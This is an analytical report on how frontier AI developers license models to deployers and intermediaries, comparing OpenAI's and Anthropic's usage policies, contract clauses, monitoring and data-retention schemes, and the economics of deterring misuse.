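# Licensing frontier AI models to downstream deployers whose incentives differ from the developer's

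## Who licenses frontier models to whom, and where their interests part

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the larger versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Few companies can afford to train one, and these companies license their models to thousands of other firms. The developer is the company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others may use it. A deployer is a firm or public body that uses someone else's model in a product, service or operation. An intermediary passes on access to a model it did not train, and a modifier changes the model itself before using or releasing it. Developers publish a usage policy that lists prohibited and restricted uses, and make it binding through the contract or licence. Misuse means any use that those terms forbid, whether or not it causes harm.

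The chains between these parties can be long. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 model providers, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In their data, IBM rents models from OpenAI for its clients' applications, and ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud. A firm at the far end of a chain may have no contract with the developer.

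In a hypothetical licensing chain, a developer supplies a model to a cloud platform. An app company rents the model through the platform and builds a tool that drafts letters and text messages for small businesses. One subscriber uses the tool to write messages that pose as a bank's fraud department and sends them to thousands of phones. The developer's usage policy forbids fraud. The app company's terms do too, because a flow-down clause in its contract requires it to impose the developer's restrictions on its customers.

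### Six routes to a model

An API lets a customer send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers. If the app company bought directly from the developer, every prompt would pass through the developer's servers. OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk level. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. By default, OpenAI also keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. A developer that sells access this way can therefore read the traffic, alter or retire the model, and cut the customer off.

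OpenAI still does not know who a customer's end users are. It recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code that represents one end user without revealing their name, and it lets OpenAI block a single person. If requests lack it, suspicious cyber activity can lead OpenAI to temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access. OpenAI describes blocking individuals in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so scam texts that impersonate a bank might never trigger such a block. Customers can also apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs, and OpenAI then holds them responsible for their users' compliance.

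On a cloud platform the developer usually sees much less. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the developer delivers its software and AWS runs a copy in accounts the developer cannot enter. According to AWS, the developer therefore has no access to logs, prompts or outputs. AWS enforces the rules instead. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems look for breaches of AWS's terms or the developer's, and AWS may email customers to ask about their activity and may suspend those that do not answer.

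The developer can still set conditions for supplying the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies a 30-day retention rule to the company's strongest models on every platform that offers them, explaining that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The rule covers the Fable models, which are generally available, and the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer that wants a Fable model must agree to let AWS keep its inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and review them. AWS does not share this data with Anthropic, so Anthropic depends on AWS to watch for misuse there.

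Aggregators and resellers add another company between developer and deployer. Vercel, a hosting company, runs a gateway through which an app company can reach models from several developers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway forwards an end-user code if the app company sets one. A developer can then act against that user alone instead of against all the app company's traffic. The developer can refuse requests from the gateway, but it relies on Vercel and the app company to choose to pass on information about where those requests came from.

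Many people use a model through a product that may not name it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) uses a customer-service chatbot as its example: one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a client firm adds safety filters and specific knowledge, and the user shapes it further in conversation. Each party generally sees and controls only the part it manages. The developer sees, at best, the text that reaches the model, but not the product's advertising or what users do with the output. It can cut off the company selling the product, but that also cuts off every honest subscriber.

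Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change how it behaves, can also be offered as a hosted service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing while the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. The host can therefore inspect the job, and can later stop serving the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that developers could screen users, run classifiers over the training data, and compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning. On Bedrock, AWS runs automated tests and may bill the customer for a job that fails because the tuned model's responses conflict with the original developer's licence terms.

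An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, can be downloaded by anyone who accepts the licence and run without the developer's servers. The developer cannot monitor, update or recall a downloaded copy. It still has the licence and can decide what to release next. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that access to weights also allows deeper changes to a model. It cites over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of its kind, many of which appear to be modified versions of other models.

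### Who knows what when the scam goes out

In the invented chain, which runs through a cloud platform, the knowledge needed to recognise the fraud lies in pieces.

| Party | What it knows | What it probably does not know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | The purpose of the messages and who receives them | Whether anyone is watching | Stop |
| App company | The subscriber's account and payment details, and any drafts it stores | Whether the subscriber acts for a real bank | Close the account |
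| Cloud platform | The app company's account and volume of use, and the text if the model's terms allow retention | Which subscriber wrote the text | Question or suspend the app company |
| Developer | The model's abilities and the terms of supply | The text, the subscriber, perhaps the app company's name | Press the platform, change the terms, withdraw the model |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that users know best what they intend to do with a system but may not know its known failures, and that no single party has all the relevant information. A scam is hard to detect from a single message, since a fake bank alert reads much like a real one. A thousand near-copies would reveal it, but they may be spread over several accounts, and only a party that stores and compares messages will notice them.

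### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. It is difficult to get one party, the agent, to act in the interest of another, the principal, when their interests differ and the agent's conduct is hard to observe. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the problem into hidden characteristics, which the agent has before the contract, and hidden actions, which it takes afterward. The paper treats an organisation as the principal and the model it adopts as the agent, but the division also applies when a developer is the principal and a deployer is the agent. An employer pays its agent and can withhold the wage, but a deployer pays the developer, so a developer that punishes a deployer by cutting it off loses a customer.

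Hidden type means that the developer does not know what kind of customer it is taking on. Careful and careless firms fill in the same sign-up form, and a large provider has too many customers to know each one well. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. One remedy is screening, in which the principal spends effort to find out, as when Anthropic admits only approved partners to its Mythos models. The other is signalling, in which the agent volunteers information. An app company that attaches safety identifiers without being required to sends only a weak signal, because a signal separates good customers from bad only if the bad ones find it hard to copy, and a dishonest firm can easily invent user codes.

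Hidden action begins once the contract is in force. The app company may be careful in January but drop its own message filter by June to save money. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a study of people delegating tasks to AI agents, Gabison and Xian (2025) list the usual remedies as monitoring and realigning incentives through reward or punishment. Punishing the right party requires monitoring, and monitoring requires someone to keep and read a customer's confidential text.

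In 2026 data retention became a point of competition between developers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, while OpenAI believed it could serve its own without keeping business customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a system that automatically compares related interactions and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic then announced its own scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Logs can sit in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns in them, and the flags go to the customer's staff.

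The two designs address hidden action differently. A flag sent to the customer helps a bank catch a rogue employee or a thief with stolen credentials. It does little when the customer is the one misusing the model, unless the developer's automated enforcement also acts on it. OpenAI's narrow signal reaches the developer, but a category and a severity score may not be enough to distinguish a scammer from a firm that trains bank staff to spot scams. Both companies were describing systems they had not yet rolled out widely.

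### Why their appetites for risk differ

Even if the developer and the app company had full information about each other, they would disagree about which customers are worth having. Suppose the scammer's subscription brings the app company $20 a month in profit and the developer $3, and that public exposure would destroy the app company, which is worth $200,000, and cost the developer $20 million in lost contracts. The account is worth keeping for the app company if the monthly chance of exposure is below one in 10,000, but for the developer only if it is below about one in 6.7 million. The figures are made up, but the mechanism is general. The party closest to the end user tends to earn the most from a suspicious user, and a small firm cannot lose more than it has, however much the victims lose.

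The gap depends on who gets the blame. Reputational exposure is the customers, staff, investment or political goodwill that a firm stands to lose if a misuse becomes known and is traced to it, so neither firm loses anything from a misuse that nobody traces. If newspapers name only the app, the developer loses nothing, keeps its $3 and becomes the more relaxed of the two. If they name only the model, the app company can close and reopen under another name.

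Courts may divide the loss differently than newspapers do. Gabison and Xian, writing about United States law, explain that a person harmed by a product can sue any link in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness, while a person harmed by a service generally has to prove it. Software has features of both. A defrauded phone owner would sensibly sue whichever party can pay, which is seldom the scammer. According to Gabison and Xian, providers resist such liability because they cannot foresee how customers will use the system and so cannot price the risk. They suggest using contracts to apportion that risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable for what. They add that courts consider how much control one party has over another when deciding whether it is liable for the other's wrongs. If judges applied that reasoning to model licences, a developer that supervised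 its deployers closely might take on more liability, which gives it a reason to supervise them less.

Deployers and developers can also differ in how far ahead they plan. An app company with six months of funding left has little reason to fear a lawsuit two years away, and a strong reason to ship before it has built a filter. Developers also hurry, under pressure from rival models, but one that expects to be selling to the same banks in ten years has more future business to lose.

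### When the deployer is the cautious party

Deployers are sometimes more cautious than the developer. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on its monitoring scheme, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It reports that many firms, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that came with data retention. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and outside reviewers at a model company are not among those permitted. Anthropic is describing its own product, but it had little reason to invent an objection to its own rule. If a bank refuses retention to protect its clients and a careless firm gets the same terms, the developer loses the data it would have used to monitor that firm.

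Deployers also depend on a supplier that can change the terms. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Fable 5 arrived in June 2026 with a condition no earlier model on Bedrock had carried. Customers had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, with possible human review. AWS has since replaced this condition with review by its own staff. Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models, but may modify or withdraw the offer. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, on written notice.

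A developer may have to withdraw a model suddenly, even if it doesn't want to. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US export-control directive, according to statements quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026), and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An app company that relied only on Fable 5 would have had nothing to sell for almost three weeks. Switching suppliers takes work because developers can lock customers in by bundling tools and deployment pipelines with their models, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out. This dependence gives more force to a developer's threat to cut off access over misuse, but it also gives deployers a reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps one with looser terms, or an open-weight model that the developer can't switch off.

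### What the evidence has to show

The question is whether contract terms and reputational exposure reduce misuse by deployers, modifiers and intermediaries, and on which licensing routes. A clean test would compare the same deployers using the same model with and without the terms. But developers impose their terms on whole classes of customer at once, so the evidence is less direct.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
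|---|---|---|
| Contract and licence texts | Which uses the developer forbids, who must police them, what sanctions are available | Compliance and enforcement; many negotiated contracts stay private |
| Economic models | Which way given incentives push each party | The size of the push in a real market |
| Experiments on fine-tuned models | What a modification does to a model's safeguards | How often modifiers make such changes, and why |
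| Surveys of the model market | What happens to terms across thousands of models or firms | Private deals, and use after download |
| Developers' enforcement figures | The misuse that a developer caught and how it responded | Misuse that it missed; outsiders can rarely check the counts |
| Individual disputes | What each side wanted and did once a term became inconvenient | How typical the case is, since quiet settlements leave no trace |
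| Studies of reputation | How customers, investors or staff react after exposure | Any restraint on misuse that nobody expects to come to light |

The map by Cen and colleagues shows the limits of even careful survey evidence. They used a language model to extract the relationships and checked 50 of them by hand. Of these, 45 matched the source on every field, one contained an error, and four had sources that could not be checked. That is good accuracy for what companies publish, but the map leaves out resale agreements that neither side announced.

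## What the contracts say

An app company that buys model access directly from a developer accepts several documents at once. The main agreement covers payment, data, liability and termination. It incorporates the usage policy and the terms for particular products, so a customer that breaks the usage policy also breaks its contract. Developers can change most of these terms without the customer's consent. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, new terms bind existing customers 30 days after Anthropic posts them.

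Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's new policy followed on 20 November. OpenAI's main contract, the Services Agreement, is harder to date. A full text from May 2025 is public, but ConductAtlas (2026) records an update in December 2025. A copy held by Carahsoft, a reseller to US public bodies, still bans customers from trading API keys or bypassing OpenAI's safety measures. The OpenAI clauses on termination and liability described below come from the May 2025 text, and their details may have changed.

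### Forbidden and high-risk uses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* agree on the worst cases. Both forbid fraud, malware, weapons development, sexual material involving children and non-consensual intimate images. The subscriber who poses as a bank's fraud department breaks both, because OpenAI's policy prohibits scams and impersonation and Anthropic's prohibits phishing.

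OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ more on uses that an honest firm might want. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's election rules target deception, such as fake messages from candidates or automated calls that hide their origin, so an openly labelled speechwriting tool for a campaign appears to comply. OpenAI bans real-money gambling, which Anthropic does not mention. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual material and anything sexual involving minors. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to decide or suggest whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. OpenAI will consider law-enforcement uses but wants to review and approve them first.

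Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) found similar variety in a wider group. The terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in place in November 2025 differed substantially in how strict and how specific their restrictions were. A deployer that one developer turns away can therefore look for another whose terms allow its product. If it finds one, the first developer has protected itself from blame but has not prevented the use.

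Both companies also attach conditions to some permitted uses. Anthropic's conditions apply to recommendations in 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. Before an employer acts on Claude's ranking of job applicants, a qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it. The employer must also tell the applicants that it used AI. Anthropic waives the human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim. If a model controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force.

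Anthropic has widened these duties. An earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited them to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, which now clearly includes an employer ranking applicants internally.

OpenAI requires human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in 12 areas. These largely match Anthropic's but add critical infrastructure, product safety components and national security. A licensed professional must be appropriately involved in tailored advice that legally requires a licence. Otherwise, OpenAI doesn't specify what qualifications the reviewer needs, and its policy has no general requirement to tell the person affected that AI was involved.

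Neither developer can easily check that the review happens. If a recruiter submits 200 CVs and gets back a ranking, the developer may be able to see both, but not whether the recruiter then read the CVs or simply rejected the bottom 150. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. This lets it question a customer it already suspects, but gives it no right to inspect the customer's systems or records.

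### The main clauses side by side

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End users | The customer must not permit them to break OpenAI's policies, and answers for all activity under its account | They must follow Anthropic's terms, and the customer answers for all activity under its account |
| Resale | No reselling of accounts and no trade in API keys; platforms that pass on direct model access need approval | No resale without express approval |
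| Rival models | No use of models or outputs to produce training material for substitutes | No building of competing products; no training of AI models on outputs without authorisation |
| Customer's data | OpenAI may use it to run the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Anthropic may not train on it by default, but may retain and review data from its strongest models |
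| Suspension | If the customer breaks the agreement or policies; without warning where necessary | If Anthropic reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the rules |
| Termination | Either side, if the other leaves a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days | The same, and Anthropic may also leave without a reason on 30 days' notice |
| Claims by outsiders | The customer covers claims about misuse, its own applications and its content | The customer covers claims about its inputs and about misuse by it or its users |
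| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |

### End users and resellers

Both contracts require the customer to make sure that its users comply, but largely let it choose how. A small app company could copy the developer's rules into its own terms, filter prompts, or do neither and rely on its users to comply. The developers specify what customers must tell users only on particular points. Anthropic's customers must warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, and a public-facing chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers who generate synthetic voices from text must disclose that the speech is artificial and require their end users to do the same.

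App companies are under pressure to enforce these rules because the developer can suspend them. If one subscriber sends scam texts, Anthropic may suspend the whole app company, because its suspension clause covers violations by any user. OpenAI has a gentler procedure for end-user accounts, under which it may ask the customer to suspend the offending account and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. OpenAI can still suspend the customer if the customer has broken the agreement. But the threat of suspension only works if the developer finds out about the scam, and these clauses don't require the app company to report its own users.

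OpenAI used to check more in advance. According to the changelog of its usage policies, it organised its rules around an "App Review" process in March 2022 and stopped requiring customers to register their applications that November, saying it would monitor for violations, both automatically and manually, instead. In economists' terms, it gave up some screening for hidden type and relied on detecting hidden action.

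The 2026 policy brings back some screening. Any platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now needs OpenAI's review and approval, which would cover a gateway like Vercel's. An application that only uses a model to power its own features is exempt, so the app company with the scamming subscriber could still start without approval. Focusing on gateways is a sensible use of limited effort, since one gateway can bring in thousands of unknown customers, but it leaves fraud inside ordinary applications to monitoring.

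Anthropic requires express approval for resale, and its usage policy forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or disguise which product is sending them. The same restriction appears in Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, which Carahsoft distributes as an authorised reseller.

### Rival models, regions and changes of ownership

A deployer can also become a competitor by collecting a model's answers and training its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's new policy bars customers from using its models or outputs to create training data, write the tasks and grading rules for a rival's training, or score and rank a rival's answers. The ban applies even if the customer does the work for someone else and never trains a model itself. Customers may still do research, software development and benchmarking within those limits.

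OpenAI says its ban is for safety, because a model trained on its outputs may acquire its models' capabilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the ban also protects OpenAI's sales. It covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, which is the test a company would choose to stop competition. A specialised model with dangerous chemistry skills and no safeguards might not count as a substitute, although other rules would forbid harmful uses of OpenAI's service to build it. Anthropic's usage policy is broader, covering any AI model trained on its outputs without permission. Its main contract also bars customers from using the service to build any competing product. Anthropic now sells so many kinds of product that a deployer may struggle to know whether it competes with one of them.

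Anthropic also requires customers and their users to comply with its policy on supported countries and regions, and bars them from providing the service to anyone in breach of it. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China. A business in Singapore with a Chinese parent could therefore lose access even if it had not misused the models. US export and sanctions rules also apply.

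A customer cannot transfer its Anthropic contract without Anthropic's consent, even to a buyer that is taking over its assets and contracts. If the buyer acquires the customer's shares instead, the customer remains the same company and a clause like this one usually doesn't apply. Anthropic can still end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. Anthropic may transfer its own side of the contract as part of a sale of substantially all its business, though the customer can end the contract at any time.

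### What a breach costs the deployer

Suspension is the fastest sanction, and Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules to impose it. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for losses during the suspension. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but may suspend access without warning where necessary.

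OpenAI's termination clause can also cost customers money. Some customers commit to a minimum amount of spending, and if the agreement ends, they immediately owe whatever remains of that commitment, unless they ended it because of OpenAI's breach. Suppose an app company has committed to spend $500,000 and has paid $200,000 when OpenAI terminates the agreement for misuse. The company owes another $300,000 and loses access to the model. The commitment gives customers a financial reason to comply, somewhat as a withheld wage does for employees.

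A developer that sued a careless deployer would recover little of its own loss. Suppose the app company in the example with the $20 million reputational loss had paid the developer $60,000 over the past year. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost business and goodwill, which make up a reputational loss, and cap any remaining liability at $60,000. OpenAI's terms allow claims for indirect losses if the customer has broken the use restrictions, but they also cap liability at 12 months of fees unless the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

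The app company's liability for claims by outsiders has no cap. If the people who received the scam texts sue the developer, the app company has to defend the claim and pay any resulting judgment. Lawyers call this an indemnity. OpenAI's is broader than Anthropic's because it covers claims related to the customer's application even if nobody broke the usage policy. Anthropic's covers claims arising from the customer's inputs and from violations by the customer or its users, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct caused the claim. But a company worth $200,000 can pay at most about $200,000, so the indemnity mainly deters large deployers, which have more to lose and probably misuse models less often.

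The developers also indemnify customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property. OpenAI won't cover infringing output if the customer or its end users disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and Anthropic covers only use that complies with its terms. A deployer worried about copyright lawsuits therefore has a financial reason to leave those features on. Few other terms in the contracts reward good behaviour, and this one influences only firms that expect to face a copyright claim.

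Disputes mostly go to private arbitration. Anthropic's customers outside Europe arbitrate in San Francisco and its European customers in Dublin. OpenAI also requires arbitration. Few outsiders will learn how an arbitrator interpreted a usage policy, so most other deployers can't adjust their conduct to the ruling.

The contracts also affect whether misuse gets traced to the developer. OpenAI and its customers need each other's written permission to publicise their relationship. Anthropic may name a customer unless that customer opts out, but a deployer required to disclose its use of AI doesn't have to mention Anthropic or Claude. A victim may therefore know that AI wrote a message without knowing which company developed the model.

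### Buying through a cloud platform

A customer who uses Anthropic's models through AWS's Bedrock service may have agreements with both companies. Anthropic (2024) published separate terms for Bedrock, under which the customer contracts directly with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who buy through a marketplace pay the marketplace and must also follow its policies. Anthropic can contractually hold deployers to its usage policy on Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, the two platforms that host its models, but it normally can't see into the account where a breach would happen.

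"Covered Models", the group that includes Fable and Mythos, are an exception. Customers agree that Anthropic may keep and review their inputs and outputs for these models, and this overrides any earlier promise not to retain data. Anthropic's terms extend this to data from cloud platforms, which it processes on the customer's behalf. As of November 2026, this right is broader than AWS's promise to keep Fable data from Anthropic suggests. A deployer comparing the two documents can assume that the contract permits sharing but that AWS's systems currently don't do it.

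### Vetted access

Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask for things that look like misuse. A security firm that tests a bank's network has to look for weaknesses and try to break in. Anthropic's usage policy allows this if the bank has authorised it. But Anthropic also runs automatic safeguards that block some requests as they arrive. A classifier that screens a request for attack code has no access to the bank's letter of authorisation, so the firm can get refusals even when it complies with every rule.

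Vetted access addresses this by letting customers prove who they are in advance. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members can get adjusted safeguards but must still follow the usage policy. Anthropic's Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, also have fewer safeguards than Fable. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved customers looser cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-6 Astra than the public gets.

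Loosening filters only for vetted security firms lets developers keep strict filters for everyone else. With a single set of filters, they would have to choose between blocking honest security firms and helping criminals. An application also gives the developer information it normally lacks, such as the customer's identity and the purpose of the work. The weakness is that developers approve a firm at one point in time. The firm can later hire a dishonest employee, have its credentials stolen, or take on a client without checking that the client owns the network it wants tested. Any of these would do more harm because the safeguards are weaker.

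Anthropic keeps more control over these customers to compensate. They must accept any additional programme terms, and Anthropic can end a programme or remove a customer from it with whatever notice those terms provide, which may be none. Removal would hurt a security firm whose business depends on this access far more than an ordinary suspension would, because a competitor's public model would not replace the access it lost. The threat of removal should therefore work better on such a firm than on an app company that can switch supplier.

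### Negotiated exceptions

Large or unusual customers can also negotiate the usage rules. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to its usage policies after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The exception covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. In the December 2024 version of its public rules, Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm.

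OpenAI has published parts of its contract with the US Department of War. It lists three limits on the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. OpenAI claims that the deal has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in such work. It was defending its own contract against a competitor's, so the comparison deserves some caution. Its point about usage policies is plausible, though, because the developer may see even less of how its model is used on classified work than on a commercial cloud.

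OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security partnerships that powerful AI in a government's hands can threaten checks and balances, and that the company is neither elected nor an oversight body. Its usage policy requires approved government customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over a demand for "any lawful use" tested how far a developer can hold a government to such limits.

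Exceptions make sense for the parties, who know details of a specific project that a general policy can't cover, but they make the public policy a less reliable guide for everyone else. Someone reading OpenAI's ban on unapproved intelligence work can't tell which agencies have approval or on what conditions.

### What was known about enforcement in 2024

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) is a useful baseline for judging how much has changed. It identifies 127 distinct restrictions in the usage policies of 30 developers. Many developers restricted uses that others allowed, and some used their policies to keep out competitors or whole industries. Most importantly, developers alone decided what counted as acceptable and rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. Klyman also warned that strict enforcement could hinder independent research and other beneficial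 uses.

Since then, the rules have become more detailed. OpenAI now has one set of policies for all its products, and in November 2026 it added approval for intermediaries and a much longer section on training rival models. Anthropic now specifies who must review a high-risk recommendation and what they must be able to do. It also lists many uses that are exempt, including general education and internal drafting, so a cautious deployer doesn't have to guess.

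The policies also disclose more about procedure. Anthropic says it may warn a customer, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. OpenAI offers an appeal to anyone who thinks it has made a mistake. But neither policy gives the number of customers warned or suspended, the rules they broke, or how long enforcement took. A deployer can learn from them what could happen but very little about how likely it is, which matters at least as much to a firm deciding whether to spend money on a filter.

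Klyman's worry about research still applies. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids unauthorised attempts to bypass its safeguards. Davidson and colleagues identify particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. The bans make sense because attackers could otherwise claim to be researchers, but they also mean that someone who wants to check independently whether a developer's safeguards work may have to break its terms or ask its permission.

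### Would a court enforce the terms?

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many restrictions in AI terms of use may not hold up in a US court. It begins with copyright, which software licences normally rely on. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and a user who breaks them infringes the copyright. Copyright protects human authorship, but a model's weights come from an automated training process. Its outputs also have no human author, at least where a person has contributed only a prompt. If copyright covers neither the weights nor the outputs, the developer may have nothing to license, and a user who ignores the conditions isn't infringing.

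OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both give the customer whatever rights, "if any", the developer has in the outputs, so the developer can't easily use those rights to control what the customer does with the outputs.

That leaves contract law, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the app company posts a million of the model's answers online and a rival developer downloads them for training, the app company may have broken its contract, but the rival never agreed to it. The same problem arises when someone passes on a copy of downloaded model weights without the licence, which may include behavioural-use clauses forbidding particular uses.

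Henderson and Lemley think some terms may be unenforceable even against a customer who agreed to them. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright in another form, and a court could decide that a ban on copying and reusing uncopyrightable text is such a claim. They find only limited help in the federal laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks. They expect bans on building competing models to fare worse than bans on harmful uses, and a promise not to commit fraud does look less like a disguised copyright claim than a promise not to train on someone's text.

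They also point to the developers' behaviour. Customers regularly broke these terms, but at the time of writing developers had done no more than suspend accounts, and none had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce the terms. That fits their theory, but it has other explanations. Court cases are slow and expensive, many violators are anonymous or poor, and a lawsuit publicizes the misuse of the developer's model. The liability caps also discourage lawsuits, since a developer that can recover only a year's fees from an ordinary deployer has little to gain by suing it.

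Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in weak enforceability, because private terms can discourage honest research, limit competition, and let companies create something like a copyright that lawmakers never granted. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They accept that, in the meantime, developers have fewer ways to stop harmful uses.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off a deployer without going to court, because it runs the model on its own servers or can press the cloud platform that does. It can do this whether or not copyright protects the weights or outputs. If Anthropic suspends an app company on a reasonable belief that a user is breaking the rules, the app company has to start any dispute, and the contract excludes compensation for the interruption. The usage policy gives the developer grounds to act and gives deployers some idea of what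 to avoid, even if the developer could not win damages for a breach.

The reply is strong for misuse that needs continued access, such as a scam that sends new messages every day, but weaker for misuse that needs access only once. A competitor that has already collected enough answers to train its model loses little when its account closes. A banned customer can also return under another name or through an intermediary, which is presumably why Anthropic's policy forbids this. A developer that has released a model's weights has no service to switch off, so it has to rely on the legal claims that Henderson and Lemley doubt.

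## What economic models predict

Taking the model away is the strongest sanction a developer has against most deployers. Whether the threat works depends on how much a deployer would gain by breaking the terms, how much it would lose without the model, and how likely the developer is to catch it and act. The condition below ties these together. It is an illustration and comes from no published model. Let g be the gain from the forbidden use, V the value of access to the model over the next-best model, and p the chance that the developer detects the use and cuts the deployer off. A deployer that cares only about expected profit keeps to the terms if

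p × V ≥ g

Suppose a forbidden use would bring a deployer $200,000, its access to the model is worth $1 million, and p is the probability that it loses access if it breaks the terms. If p is 0.10, the deployer risks an expected loss of $100,000 to gain $200,000, so it breaks the terms. If p is 0.25, the expected loss is $250,000, so it complies. The break-even point is 0.20.

The value of access, V, falls whenever a rival releases a comparable model. If a rival's model cuts V to $300,000, the probability of detection, p, must reach 0.67 to deter the same deployer from breaking the terms, even though the terms and the developer's monitoring haven't changed. Once V drops below $200,000, even certain detection isn't enough. V is also lower for a deployer that doesn't expect to stay in business long. If the $1 million consists of $50,000 a month over 20 months, a firm with funding for only six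 months values access at $300,000.

A deployer whose license is terminated can owe money as well as lose access. Under a minimum-spending commitment like the one in OpenAI's contract, a deployer with $300,000 left to pay would owe that amount on termination. Adding this debt to a V of $300,000 halves the required p to 0.33, but the debt deters only a deployer that could pay it.

Suspending deployers by mistake weakens the threat. If the developer also cuts off honest deployers with probability f, perhaps because a filter misclassifies their traffic, compliance no longer guarantees access and the condition becomes (p − f) × V ≥ g. With p at 0.25 and V at $1 million, complying and cheating have the same expected payoff when f is 0.05, and cheating has the higher one when f is 0.10. A developer that tightens its filters may get no extra compliance if they catch more honest deployers as well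 as more cheaters.

### When the developer would rather keep the customer

For p to be high, the developer has to notice the breach and then be willing to lose the customer. Let R be what the customer is worth to the developer, H the loss the developer would suffer if the misuse became known as the work of its model, and q the chance that someone traces the breach to it. The developer cuts the customer off if

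q × H > R

If a customer is worth $5 million and the possible loss from exposure, H, is $100 million, the developer gains from cutting the customer off only when the probability of that loss, q, exceeds 5%. If q is 3%, the expected loss is $3 million, so the developer does better to keep the customer. The deployer's chance of being cut off, p, is then zero, however good the monitoring is. For a customer worth $60,000, the threshold is only 0.06%. The same written terms can therefore bind a small app company tightly and a large one hardly at all. The size of H depends on how customers, staff and investors react to exposure, which is an empirical question.

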